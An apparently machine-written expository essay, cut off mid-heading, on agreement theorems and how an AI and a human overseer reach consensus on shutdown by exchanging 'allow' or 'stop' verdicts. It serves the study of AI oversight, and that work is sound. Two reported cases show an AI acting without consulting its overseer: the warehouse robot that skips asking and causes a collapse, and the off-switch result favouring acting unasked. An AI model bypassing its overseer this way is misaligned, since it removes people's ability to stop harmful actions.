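# Agreeing on shutdown by exchanging only "allow" or "stop" verdicts

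## The question and what is needed to follow it

Agreement theorems are results in probability theory and game theory about people who start with the same beliefs, see different evidence, and then learn something about each other's conclusions. Robert Aumann proved the first one, for probabilities, in 1976. Later authors extended it to decisions, which makes it relevant to overseeing AI systems. An AI system that proposes an action often has evidence about it that its human overseer lacks, and the overseer knows things the AI does not. Suppose they can exchange only a one-word recommendation, "allow" or "stop". Each can still treat the other's word as a clue to what the other has seen, revise their own recommendation, and answer again. The question is whether their recommendations must eventually match, and whether the one they settle on is right.

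Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that proposes to pull an item off a top shelf at high speed. The robot can tell from its depth cameras and force sensors that the item rests on a partly collapsed bracket and that the pull will bring the stack down into the aisle. The floor operator cannot read the sensor data. She puts the chance of a hazard at 0.30, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot predicts this and, because asking carries a penalty, pulls the item without asking, and the stack falls. If both had understood beforehand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request alone would have been enough for her to stop it.

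In Tong's model, the operator's private knowledge is about her own priorities, such as how she weighs a spill against a slow shift. The case becomes more even if she can see the aisle, which the robot cannot, and if each of them announces a one-word verdict on the proposed pull, either "allow" or "stop".

### States, cells and posteriors

Suppose there are just four ways things could stand, and before looking both parties think them equally likely.

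| State | What the robot sees | What the operator sees | If the pull goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bent bracket | empty aisle | bracket gives way: harm |
| 2 | bent bracket | empty aisle | bracket holds: no harm |
| 3 | straight bracket | empty aisle | no harm |
| 4 | straight bracket | someone in the aisle | harm |

Each row is a state, which is one complete way things might be as far as the decision is concerned. Both parties start from the same probabilities, here a quarter for each row, called the common prior. The robot can tell only whether a bracket is bent or straight, so it cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or state 3 from state 4. A set of states that a party cannot tell apart is a cell. The robot's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The operator, who sees only the aisle, has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4}. A party's cells together form its partition. *Information and Learning in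 Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses the same states and cells, without the warehouse story, to explain what Aumann's theorem requires.

Both parties know the table, including what the other can see. Liang points out that the framework can still represent doubts about the other's information. If the robot is unsure whether the operator is watching the aisle, we split each state into two, one where she is watching and one where she is not.

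A party's posterior is its probability of harm given its own information. It equals the prior probability of the harmful states in the party's cell divided by the prior probability of the whole cell. Suppose the true state is 2, in which the bracket is bent but will hold and the aisle is empty. The robot's cell is {1, 2}, and one of those two states is harmful, so its posterior is 1/2. The operator's cell is {1, 2, 3}, and one of those three states is harmful, so her posterior is 1/3.

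### From a posterior to a verdict

Whether 1/3 is low enough to go ahead depends on the stakes. Say that allowing a harmless action gains 2, allowing a harmful one loses 3, and stopping gives 0 either way. If the posterior is p, allowing is worth on average

2(1 − p) − 3p = 2 − 5p.

This is negative, so stopping is better, exactly when p is above 0.4. A party that decides this way follows a threshold rule, saying "stop" when its posterior is above 0.4 and "allow" otherwise. At exactly 0.4 the two verdicts are worth the same, and choosing "allow" is a convention. In the warehouse, the robot's posterior is 1/2, so it says "stop", and the operator's is 1/3, so the operator says "allow".

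In general, a gain of G and a loss of L give a threshold of G/(G + L). Tong's operator stands to gain 430 from a safe pull and lose 840 from a hazardous one, so her threshold is 430/1270, or about 0.34, and her probability of 0.30 is just below it. A penalty for stopping raises the threshold. If every stop in the warehouse carries a penalty of 0.5, stopping is better only when 2 − 5p is below −0.5, which means p is above 0.5.

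The robot and the operator use the same threshold because they are assumed to share one set of payoffs. If the operator minded an accident more and stopped at any probability above 0.2, the two could see identical evidence, agree on a posterior of 0.3, and still give opposite verdicts forever.

### Common knowledge and Aumann's theorem

A party knows something if it holds in every state of the party's cell. In state 2 the robot knows that the operator's posterior is 1/3, because states 1 and 2 both lie in her cell {1, 2, 3}. She knows that the robot's posterior is 1/2, because it is 1/2 in both of the robot's cells. So each knows the other's posterior, and the two differ. But the operator doesn't know that the robot knows hers. The state could be 3 for all she knows, and then the robot would see a straight bracket and could not rule out state 4, in which she sees someone in the aisle and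 her posterior is 1.

Something is common knowledge when both parties know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end, which excludes doubts of this kind at every level. Liang tests for this by imagining an ant that starts at the true state and can take any number of steps, each to a state that shares a cell with its current one in either party's partition. The thing is common knowledge if it holds in every state the ant can reach. From state 2 the ant reaches 1 and 3 through the operator's cell, and from 3 it reaches 4 through the robot's. The operator's posterior is not 1/3 in state 4, so it is not common knowledge in state 2 that her posterior is 1/3.

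Aumann proved that if two parties have a common prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then the posteriors are equal. The proof uses all the ground that the ant can cover, which consists of whole cells of the robot's. The robot's posterior must be the same number on each of these cells, or that number would not be common knowledge. The probability of harm over the entire ground is an average of these equal numbers, so it equals the robot's posterior. The ground also consists of whole cells of the operator's, so by the same averaging that probability equals her posterior too, and the two posteriors are equal.

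Michael Bacharach extended the theorem from probabilities to decisions. His version requires the decision rule to satisfy union consistency, which *Agreeing on Decisions* (2013) calls the sure-thing principle. Under this condition, a rule that gives the same verdict on each of several separate sets of states also gives that verdict on all of them combined.

### Announcing posteriors until they match

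Aumann's theorem applies once the posteriors are common knowledge, but it does not show how they become so. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, described a process by which this happens. One party announces its posterior. The other discards every state in which the first would have announced a different number, recomputes, and announces its own posterior. They continue taking turns, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that they always end in agreement if they have a common prior and finitely many cells. Announcements can rule out states only finitely many times. When neither party's announcements can rule out any more, both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

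In the warehouse, the robot speaks first. It announces 1/2, as it would have in any state, so the operator learns nothing. She announces 1/3, which rules out state 4, where she would have announced 1. The robot still cannot tell state 1 from state 2, so it repeats 1/2. This time the announcement is informative, because with state 4 ruled out, the robot would have announced 0 in state 3. The operator therefore rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2. Both are now at 1/2, and under the threshold rule both would stop the pull.

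The repetition can last much longer than this. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct an example in which both parties repeat the same conflicting posteriors for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. Liang shows that the number of steps is always less than the total number of cells in the two parties' partitions. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite series of alternating posteriors could open such an exchange between two perfect reasoners, for some prior and some partitions, unless one party announces 0 or 1 and the other does not immediately agree. So an observer who reads a short transcript of a stubborn disagreement cannot conclude that either side is reasoning badly.

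### Why announce verdicts instead

In this process, each party must state an exact probability and then work out what the other could have seen to arrive at the probability it stated. People find this second step hard. In a forum review of the 1982 paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, the reviewer imagines hearing that the other side's credence is now 70% and having no idea what to infer from it.

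A verdict is easier to give and quicker to take in. Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, analyze a form of the exchange in which each party announces the action it currently thinks best. A message takes log m bits when there are m possible actions, so "allow" or "stop" takes one bit. One of their motivating cases is a physician and a diagnostic model with complementary evidence about a patient, who must reach a treatment decision after an exchange short enough for a person to manage.

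A verdict is also enough for a shutdown, because an off switch has only two positions. Tong considers a choice between accepting and shutting down the accurate model of an overseer without technical training, who can refuse the high-speed pull but can't suggest a better grasp.

A verdict reveals little about the posterior behind it. Under a threshold of 0.4, a party at 0.41 and a party at 0.99 both say "stop". In the warehouse example, the operator's "allow" removes state 4, just as her posterior of 1/3 did, and the robot's second "stop" removes state 3. The exchange ends with the same result as when they exchanged posteriors. But the proof of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis is about posteriors, and one cannot assume that it holds for coarser messages.

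### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modeled a robot that must decide whether to let a human stop it. The robot can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The action is worth U to the human, and being off is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but has only a probability distribution over U, while she knows U itself. If she is rational, she presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose the action is worth 2 if it is good and −3 if it is harmful, and the robot puts the probability of harm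 at 0.3. Acting at once is worth 2 − 5 × 0.3 = 0.5 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because the human stops the harmful actions. The difference of 0.9 is the expected loss she prevents.

That result assumes the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Chance picks a state, and each side gets its own partial observation of it. The AI has the same three moves as before, the human has the same two replies, and both receive the same payoff. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs operating system version 1.0 or 2.0, and the AI knows whether its deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly.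 Running modern code is worth 5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, where it crashes the machine. If the AI always waits, the user does best to allow on 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, and they average 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, they average 7/4. So even with a rational human and a shared goal, the best joint policy can have the AI act without giving the human a chance to stop it. If each could tell the other what it had seen, they would run the code only in the two matching cases and average 2. Garber and colleagues also study a version with messages beforehand, which can make the AI defer less. The game itself has at most one question and one answer, whereas an exchange of verdicts can take as many turns as the two parties need.

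### What "right" can mean

Consensus means that the parties' verdicts match and that no further exchange of verdicts would change them. Whether the shared verdict is right depends on what "right" means, and the warehouse example is enough to distinguish the possible meanings.

A verdict is right in fact if it is "stop" when the action would do harm and "allow" when it would not. In state 2 the bracket would have held, so the consensus on "stop" was wrong in fact. Yet nothing that either party had seen could have shown them so. A different standard is the pooled decision, the verdict they would reach if each told the other everything it had seen. Pooling in state 2 leaves them with {1, 2}, a posterior of 1/2 and the verdict "stop", which is what they settled on. By that standard they were right. One can also ask whether the exchange did better than either party would have done alone, and this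 is a question about averages over all the states:

- The robot alone is always at 1/2, always stops, and earns 0.
- The operator alone allows in states 1, 2 and 3 and earns (−3 + 2 + 2)/4 = 0.25.
- The pooled decision allows only in state 3 and earns 0.5, and the exchange of verdicts earns the same.
- Someone who knew the true state would allow in states 2 and 3 and earn 1.

Exchanging verdicts can earn less than pooling information. In Liang's second four-state case, each party learns one of two yes-or-no facts, and everything depends on how the two combine. The file deletion story fits this case if the payoffs are 2, 3 and 0 and harm occurs whenever the code and the operating system don't match. The user knows only the version and the AI knows only the type of code, so each has a posterior of 1/2. Both say "stop", as they would have whatever they had seen, so neither learns anything from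 the other. Their consensus earns 0, no more than either would have earned alone, while pooling would have settled the matter and earned 1. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis noted this kind of gap in 1982 and found it rare when the parties exchange exact posteriors.

Of these standards, equality with the pooled decision is the best test of an exchange, and from here on "right" without qualification means that. Testing whether the verdict is right in fact would blame the exchange for lacking evidence that nobody had. Testing whether it does better than either party alone is too easy to pass. In the warehouse, a procedure that earned 0.3 would pass, although the two parties' combined evidence was enough for 0.5. The pooled decision also has weaknesses as a standard. It depends on the common prior, so if bent brackets give way far more often than both parties believe, the pooled verdict will reflect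 that mistake. Full disclosure can also take far too long. Bedaywi and colleagues note that revealing everything may take arbitrarily more bits than a good decision requires. An overseer with a minute to decide may reasonably accept a verdict that falls a little short of the pooled decision.

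## Checking that the verdict rule can force agreement

In the warehouse, the robot and the operator agreed after exchanging a few verdicts. Whether two parties will always agree depends on the rule that turns each party's information into "allow" or "stop". Some sensible-looking rules leave the parties contradicting each other forever, and a designer can check for this on paper before the parties exchange any verdicts.

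If f is the verdict rule, then f({1, 2}) is the verdict of a party that knows only that the state is 1 or 2. The rule is union consistent if f(A ∪ B) = x whenever the sets A and B have no state in common and f(A) = f(B) = x. Cave used this name for the condition in *Learning to agree* (1983). Bacharach called it the sure-thing principle, a name he took from the statistician Leonard Savage.

Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, illustrate the condition with a detective called Alice. If she would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain was type A, B, AB or O, perhaps for a different reason each time, she should arrest him without sending the stain to the laboratory. They also retell a story in which Alice and a colleague, Bob, who trained at the same police school, investigate the same murder under orders not to share evidence. The night before the arrest, they tell each other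 only whom they plan to arrest. Once those plans are common knowledge, the two must arrest the same person, although neither knows the other's clues.

### The theorem and its proof

Cave and Bacharach independently proved the result behind this story. Suppose the AI and the overseer each have finitely many cells and use the same union-consistent rule. If their verdicts are common knowledge between them, the verdicts are the same.

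The proof closely follows Aumann's. Let M be the set of states that Liang's ant can reach from the true state. As before, M consists of whole cells of the AI's, and common knowledge requires the AI's verdict to be x on each of them. The cells do not overlap, so by union consistency we can combine them one at a time until we have all of M, and the verdict stays x. Hence f(M) = x. M also consists of whole cells of the overseer's, and the verdict on each of those is y, so f(M) = y by the same argument. The rule gives M only one verdict, so x = y.

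In the file-deletion case, where both parties always say "stop", M contains all four combinations of code and operating system. The AI's two cells give f(M) = "stop", and so do the user's two cells. Neither party ever has M as their information, because each always knows one of the two facts. The proof still relies on the verdict for M, and critics have attacked this step, as we will see.

The theorem does not include a common prior as an assumption because the requirement that both parties use "the same rule" takes its place. Two parties with different priors will usually attach different verdicts to some set of states, so they have different rules. Different stakes can also give them different rules, as with the operator who minded an accident more than the robot did, even though each party's rule is union consistent on its own.

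For two parties, a designer has to check that the rule satisfies union consistency and that both parties share it. Union consistency is too weak when three or more parties pass messages privately.

### Rules that pass

The threshold rule passes because a posterior on a combined set is an average. Let A and B be sets without common states, with prior probabilities a and b and posteriors of harm p and q. The posterior on A ∪ B is

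(ap + bq)/(a + b),

which lies between p and q. If p and q are both above 0.4, so is the average, and if neither is above 0.4, neither is the average. In the warehouse, {1, 2} has a posterior of 1/2 and {4} has a posterior of 1. Together they have 2/3, and the verdict is "stop" on all three sets.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that a rule depends only on the posterior probability of harm, and that the parties' cells can come in any proportions. To pass, a rule that gives the same verdict at posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 must also give it at every weighted average of the two, which means every posterior in between. Bonanno and Nehring call a function of beliefs with this property proper. Each verdict must then cover an unbroken stretch of the line from 0 to 1. Either a single cut-off separates the two verdicts, or one verdict covers the whole line. So threshold rules are the only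 rules of this kind that pass, apart from those that always give the same verdict.

More generally, a rule passes if every available action has a fixed payoff in each state and the party picks the action with the highest average payoff. Tarbush (2016) notes in *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results* that Cave had already observed this. Ties can still prevent agreement. If two of five equally likely states are harmful, the posterior probability of harm is exactly 0.4, and "allow" and "stop" have the same average payoff. If the AI allows at a tie and the overseer stops, they can have identical evidence and still disagree forever. Each considers the other's verdict as good as its own, but the system has no verdict to act on. Tossing a coin for each set of states does not fix this, because two cells might both get "allow" while their union gets "stop".

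Krasucki (1988), in *Knowledge, consensus and communication*, proved that two remedies work for a rule that counts every state as a vote for or against and follows the majority. One is a fixed default for ties that both parties share. The other is a third word, "undecided", which passes the test because combining two tied sets gives another tie. In Bonanno and Nehring's version, each party names all the actions that are best for it, so a party at 0.4 announces both.

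A party can also ignore probabilities and say "stop" whenever its cell contains any harmful state. This worst-case rule passes, because if A contains a harmful state, so does A ∪ B, and if neither A nor B contains one, their union doesn't. Krasucki obtained this result as a special case of a ranking rule, in which the verdict depends only on the highest-ranked state that the party cannot rule out. The worst-case rule ranks harmful states at the top. Krasucki also interprets the ranking rule in terms of disagreeing experts, where a party follows the most trusted expert who, for all it knows, might be right.

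A bad rule can pass the test. In the warehouse, each of the robot's cells and each of the operator's cells contains a harmful state, so under the worst-case rule both say "stop" from the start, whatever they see, and earn 0. A rule that returned "stop" for every set of states would also pass. Agreement can also fail when the two parties use different rules, even if both rules are good. If the AI uses a threshold and the overseer uses the worst case, they disagree permanently over a harm that both consider 10% likely.

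### A shutdown rule that never settles

Suppose an AI proposes a maintenance job on a server. One script works on version 1.0 of the operating system and another on version 2.0, and the server is equally likely to be running either. The right script gains 2, the wrong one loses 3, and stopping gives 0. A cautious designer writes the rule "allow only if you are sure which software version is running". The rule seems justified, because someone who knows the version can gain 2, while someone who has to guess can expect (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, which is worse than stopping.

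The AI can read the version and the overseer cannot. The AI's cells are {1.0} and {2.0}, and it says "allow" in both, so the overseer learns nothing from its verdict. The overseer's only cell is {1.0, 2.0}, where it says "stop", so the AI learns nothing from that verdict either. Both verdicts are common knowledge from the start, and the two repeat them forever. The rule fails union consistency because it gives "allow" on {1.0} and on {2.0} but "stop" on their union.

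Krasucki proved that every failure of union consistency leads to a deadlock like this one for some pair of parties. Suppose a rule has f(A) = f(B) = p, where A and B do not overlap, but f(A ∪ B) = q, a different verdict. Suppose also that the first party can tell A, B and the remaining states apart, while the second can tell only whether the state lies in A ∪ B. If it does, the first party announces p. The second would have heard p in every state it considers possible, so it rules out nothing and announces q. The first party already knew it would, so neither verdict ever changes. For two parties, union consistency is therefore necessary as well as sufficient if the rule has to work whatever the parties can see. A designer who knows exactly what each party can see has less to check, because a rule that violates union consistency still forces agreement if the violation never arises from those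 parties' cells.

The server case deadlocks because the AI's "allow" covers two different plans, running the first script on version 1.0 and running the second on version 2.0. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, describes a bet with the same structure. Savage had argued for the sure-thing principle with the example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would, and so should buy it without knowing. Lederman supposes the same businessman can bet with a bookmaker whose odds match his own probabilities and who charges a small fee. If he knew which party would win, he would bet on it, but without knowing he should not bet. Lederman uses the case to show that Savage's story is not enough to support the principle, and notes that it is controversial whether the case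 counts against the formal principle.

In an example of Tarbush's, someone takes an umbrella if she knows it is very sunny and also if she knows it is raining hard. She should take it if she knows only that it is one or the other. The same umbrella works in both kinds of weather, so she can carry it without knowing how she will use it.

There are several ways to repair the server rule. The parties can use three words, one for each script and one for stopping. If the AI then says "run the first script", the overseer learns the version and agrees. They can also judge one script at a time. Running the first script gains 2 on version 1.0 and loses 3 on version 2.0, so a threshold rule applies. An overseer who gives version 1.0 a probability of 1/2 starts with "stop" and changes to "allow" when the AI says "allow". Or "allow" can mean "let the AI run the script that it can see is right". Allowing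 is then worth 2 on either version, so an overseer who trusts the AI's reading should agree at once. She doesn't have to learn the version, as the original rule required, because only the AI needs to know it.

In each repair, the payoff of "allow" in a given state is the same whoever says it. Any proposed rule can be checked by listing the payoff of "allow" in every state. If an entry depends on how much the speaker knows, the averaging argument no longer applies. A monitor that says "handle it" when it is confident either way and "escalate" when it is unsure has the same defect. Posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9 both lead to "handle it", but their average, 0.5, leads to "escalate".

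### Rules that use more than one probability

Cautious designers may not want to rely on a single prior. Suppose the AI can read a gauge that is equally likely to show high or low, and there are two models of what the reading means. Under one model, the probability of harm is 0.6 after a high reading and 0.1 after a low one. The other model swaps these probabilities. The rule is to stop if either model puts the probability above 0.4. Whatever the gauge shows, one of the models gives 0.6, so the AI always says "stop". The overseer cannot see the gauge, so for her both models give (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, and she always says "allow". The rule therefore fails union consistency, although a threshold rule based on either model alone would pass.

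Lederman points out that Aumann's theorem still holds for sets of priors if the parties share the whole resulting set of posteriors, because the theorem applies to each prior separately. In the gauge case, the AI would announce 0.6 under one model and 0.1 under the other, and the overseer could infer the reading from which model gave which number. A one-word verdict leaves out that information.

Krasucki gives a starker example of failure using Dempster–Shafer belief functions, which let a person assign weight to a set of states without dividing it among the members. There are two states, with a weight of 1/4 on each alone and 1/2 on the pair. A party's degree of belief in a hypothesis is the total weight on the sets contained in its information. Someone who knows the state has a belief of 1/4, whichever state it is, and someone who does not know has a belief of 1. If the hypothesis is that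 the action does harm and the threshold for "stop" is 0.4, the informed party says "allow" forever and the uninformed party says "stop" forever.

### States of knowledge that nobody could be in

The theorem's proof needs a verdict for M, and the condition needs verdicts for combinations of cells. Moses and Nachum objected in 1990 that such verdicts may have no meaning. A party's cells never overlap, so no combination of two of them is one of its cells. For example, the robot's cells {1, 2} and {3, 4} combined would describe a robot that has not noticed whether the bracket is bent, but in the table the robot always notices. Requiring both parties to use the same rule causes a similar problem. The robot then needs a verdict for the operator's cell {1, 2, 3}, which is the information of someone who has seen that the aisle is empty, but the robot cannot see the aisle.

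*Agreeing to disagree* (Tarbush, 2011) shows how odd this can get with the example of a coin in a box. One person looks into the box while a second watches the first look. If we combine the first person's cells, "heads" and "tails", then in every state of the combined set the second person knows that the first knows which side is up. So the first person would know that the second knows this, yet would not know which side is up.

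Bonanno and Nehring report a counterexample that Moses and Nachum built from this oddity. One of three suspects, A, B or C, is guilty, and two detectives follow the same procedure. A detective who knows who is guilty indicts that person. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and one who has cleared nobody arrests nobody. Columbo has cleared C and plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans no arrest. Maigret knows that Columbo has cleared either B or C, but Columbo would arrest A in both cases, so Maigret learns nothing from Columbo's plan and they still disagree.

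The procedure passes the test when applied to the list of suspects, because no two disjoint sets of suspects lead to the same action. It fails when applied to complete states, which also record whom Columbo has cleared. Both of Columbo's cells lead to the arrest of A, but their union leads to no arrest. Moses and Nachum argue that this failure should not count against the procedure, because to be in Maigret's position, Columbo would have to know that he had cleared B or C without having cleared either.

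Moses and Nachum's solution adds a function that picks out the relevant information in any set of states, and makes verdicts depend only on that information. As Tarbush noted in 2011, this solution needs a stronger sure-thing principle that also covers overlapping sets. Columbo's procedure fails this principle, since {A, B} and {A, C} both lead to the arrest of A and the full list does not. The threshold rule fails it too. Suppose a machine has one of three equally likely faults, A, B or C, and only A is dangerous. The probability of danger is 1/2 on {A, B}, 1/2 on {A, C} and 1/3 on all three. With a threshold of 0.4, the verdict is "stop" on each of the two pairs and "allow" on all three.

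Aumann and Hart replied in 2006 by describing states in sentences and letting decisions depend only on facts about the world, never on what the parties know about each other. This gives a clear meaning to not knowing a fact. Tarbush's 2011 solution is similar. In 2016, Tarbush objected that people often do act on what others know, as when a client pays for advice only because she knows that the analyst is better informed. An overseer who lets the AI choose the script because the AI has read the version is also acting on what another party knows.

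Samet replied in 2010 with a condition that relates the decisions of two people, rather than one person's decisions in two possible situations. Under this condition, if you know that someone is better informed than you and you know what they have decided, you decide the same. Suppose an auditor knows less than both the AI and the overseer, and both verdicts are common knowledge among all three. The auditor must adopt both the AI's verdict and the overseer's, so the two cannot differ. In the server case, this condition would make the overseer allow the job, because the AI is better informed and its verdict is "allow". Tarbush notes a drawback, which is that the proof needs such an auditor to exist.

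Tarbush's own answer is to keep Bacharach's condition and add states in which it makes sense. For each combination of a party's cells, there are new states in which that party cannot tell the cells apart, while everyone else's information stays the same. Nobody in the model considers these states possible. *Agreeing on Decisions* described them as situations in which a party imagines itself to be more ignorant, but by 2016 Tarbush treated the party as actually more ignorant there. The rule now needs verdicts only for combinations of a party's own cells, and two parties have to agree only on sets that each can form by combining its own cells. As Tarbush says in a note, the theorem still follows by nearly the same proof. Tarbush presents the new states as a way to give the verdicts a proper interpretation.

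Lederman's simpler reply is that if the rule describes how anyone should respond to a body of evidence, it does not matter whether this particular party could ever have that evidence.

This reply is especially strong when the rule is a threshold on the probability of harm and the parties share a prior. The prior covers complete states, so the posterior can be calculated on any set that has positive probability. The proof uses f(M) only as a number to compare with 0.4, so nobody has to be able to hold M as their information. In the example of the three faults, suppose that exactly one fault is present, and that the AI runs a test that always clears one of the harmless faults, B or C, and never clears a fault that is present. If the fault is A, the test is equally likely to clear B or C.

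| Fault | Test clears | Prior probability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/6 | yes |
| A | C | 1/6 | yes |
| B | C | 1/3 | no |
| C | B | 1/3 | no |

When the test clears C, the probability of harm is still 1/3, so both parties should say "allow". The states in which the test clears C have a total probability of 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2, and the harmful ones contribute 1/6, which gives a posterior of (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3. An AI that makes the Monty Hall mistake will reason that A and B are left, so the chance of harm is 1/2, and it will say "stop" after every test. The overseer, who has not seen the result, is at 1/3 and says "allow". This is the deadlock of Columbo and Maigret with probabilities added.

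So a designer should run the check on complete states, which include what each party would have seen, rather than on a bare list of faults. The objection still applies when the rule does not come from probabilities. A written procedure may have no entry for some combination of cells. A classifier trained only on real sensor readings may give any output when the reading is missing, and then the designer has not chosen its verdict on the combined set.

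### What the parties must know about each other

Even a union-consistent rule and a shared prior are not enough to guarantee agreement. Lederman argues that Aumann's proof implicitly assumes that four things are common knowledge: which prior the parties share, that each party updates on it correctly, that a party who knows something knows that it knows it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood. Lederman constructed cases in which one of these is true but not common knowledge, and the parties' posteriors differ permanently.

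Suppose there are six states, with harm in the even-numbered ones. Evens cannot distinguish the states within each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Its prior is always uniform over the six states, so it always assigns harm a probability of 1/2. Odds cannot distinguish the states within {1, 2, 3} or within {4, 5, 6}. In the first three states, Odds also has a uniform prior and assigns harm a probability of 1/3. In the last three, its prior is 4/9 on state 5 and 1/9 on each of the others, so its posterior probability of harm is (2/9)/(6/9) = 1/3.

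Now let the true state be 1. Both parties have the same prior and update correctly. Under a threshold of 0.4, Evens says "stop" and Odds says "allow". Each would give that verdict in every state, so the verdicts carry no information. Odds knows that they share a prior, but cannot rule out state 3. In state 3, Evens could not rule out state 4, where Odds would have the other prior.

Doubts about a party's competence can also block agreement. Another of Lederman's examples again has six equally likely states, and the event is {1, 6}. Arnheim has the cells {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, so his probability for the event is always 1/3. Diotima has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. In the first, she correctly arrives at 1/2. In the second, she should arrive at 1/4 but would miscalculate and get 1/2. If the true state is 1, she makes no error, but Arnheim learns nothing from her announcement because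 she would have announced 1/2 in either cell. If he were sure of her arithmetic, then under the 0.4 threshold he would infer from her "stop" that the state was 1 or 2, move to 1/2, and agree. An overseer who thinks the AI might miscalculate in some situation can be stuck in the same way, even when the AI has calculated correctly.

If evidence can be false, we can construct a case with only two states, one good and one bad. One party is certain that all is well in both states, but is wrong in the bad one. The other party cannot tell the states apart and, if they are equally likely, puts the chance of harm at 1/2. In the good state, everything each party believes is true. Still, the confident party's "allow" gives the other no information, because the other would have heard it in the bad state too.

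Lederman wanted to show that lasting disagreement among rational people does not prove that they have different priors. For anyone designing an exchange of verdicts, his examples show that it matters how the parties learn the rules. Krasucki illustrates this with an old puzzle about three men who must each work out the color of his own hat. Someone announces in front of all three that at least one hat is blue. If all the hats are blue, and the men say in turn whether they know their own color, the third can work out his. If each man learned the same fact from a private letter, the third could not, because he would not know whether the others had received theirs. Repeated assurances do not solve this problem. In another of Lederman's examples, two parties commonly know that they share a prior but not which prior it is, and one party's probability stays at 2/3 while the other's stays at 1/2.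 For any number n, one can extend the example so that they know the prior, know that they know it, and so on to depth n, and still disagree.

With the AI and the overseer both present, a designer can announce the prior, the payoffs, the tie-breaking convention and what each party can see. That covers the first assumption on Lederman's list. Announcing that the AI updates correctly and never acts on false evidence is not enough, because the overseer still has to believe it.

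## Running the exchange and knowing when it is over

Once both parties know the prior, the payoffs, the tie-breaking convention and each other's cells, they can start exchanging verdicts. Each step is mechanical, but it is harder to tell when the exchange is over, because both parties can say "allow" and still be about to change to "stop".

### The procedure

Both parties keep the same list of states. At the start, the list contains every state, with its probability and whether the action would do harm in that state. A state is standing while it is on the list. The parties then repeat four steps.

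1. The party whose turn it is computes its posterior from the standing states in its own cell.
2. It announces the verdict that the threshold rule gives.
3. Both parties go through the standing states. For each one, they work out what the speaker would have announced if that state were true, and they strike it off if the speaker would have given the other verdict.
4. The turn passes to the other party.

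Step 3 takes the most work. The overseer cannot see which cell the AI is in, but she knows all its cells, so she can compute its verdict for each one and strike the states in cells that don't match the verdict it announced. The AI learns nothing about the world from its own announcement, but it strikes the same states because it must know what she can now rule out to interpret her next verdict. *No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (2025) calls the states left on the list the public information.

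A party may also fail to answer. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis suggest treating silence as a repetition of what the silent party last said. That works if both parties know the convention and the silent party is listening. If an operator has left her desk, an AI that counts her silence as a second "allow" will rule out states without any evidence.

### An example with nine states

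The following case adapts one by Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis. There are nine equally likely states, and the action causes harm in states 3 and 4. The AI's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. The overseer's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The stakes are the same as in the warehouse case, so the threshold is 0.4. If the true state is 1 and the AI speaks first, the exchange runs as follows.

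| Turn | Speaker | Standing states in the speaker's cell | Posterior | Verdict | States standing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | allow | 1 to 9 |
| 2 | Overseer | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/2 | stop | 1 to 4 |
| 3 | AI | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | allow | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | Overseer | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 | allow | 1 to 3 |

The AI's posterior is 1/3 in its first two cells and 0 in the third, so it would open with "allow" in any state, and the overseer learns nothing from turn 1. Her "stop" rules out states 5 to 9, where she would have been certain that the action was harmless. The AI then repeats "allow". In state 4, the AI's cell {4, 5, 6} would have shrunk to {4} and the AI would have said "stop", so the overseer rules out state 4. Her posterior falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and she changes her verdict to "allow".

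The AI's second "allow" was better evidence than its first because it came after the overseer's "stop". This gave her a reason to change her verdict, though someone reading only the words might think she gave in to an AI that kept repeating itself.

If the true state is 4, the first two turns are the same. The AI is then left with {4}, so it is certain of harm and says "stop". The overseer rules out states 1 to 3 and also says "stop". The verdicts are allow, stop, stop, stop. The AI began with the same posterior in states 1 and 4, but the overseer's "stop" at turn 2 changes its verdict in state 4 but not in state 1.

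In states 5 to 9, both say "allow" throughout. Over all nine states, the exchange earns 11/9 on average. Acting alone, the AI would always allow and earn 8/9, while the overseer would allow only in states 5 to 9 and earn 10/9.

If the AI had opened by announcing its posterior instead of a verdict, it would have said 1/3 in states 1 to 6 and 0 in states 7 to 9, and the overseer could have ruled out the last three at once. In this case she already knew that none of them was the true state, so she lost no information by hearing only the verdict.

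### Why the exchange ends

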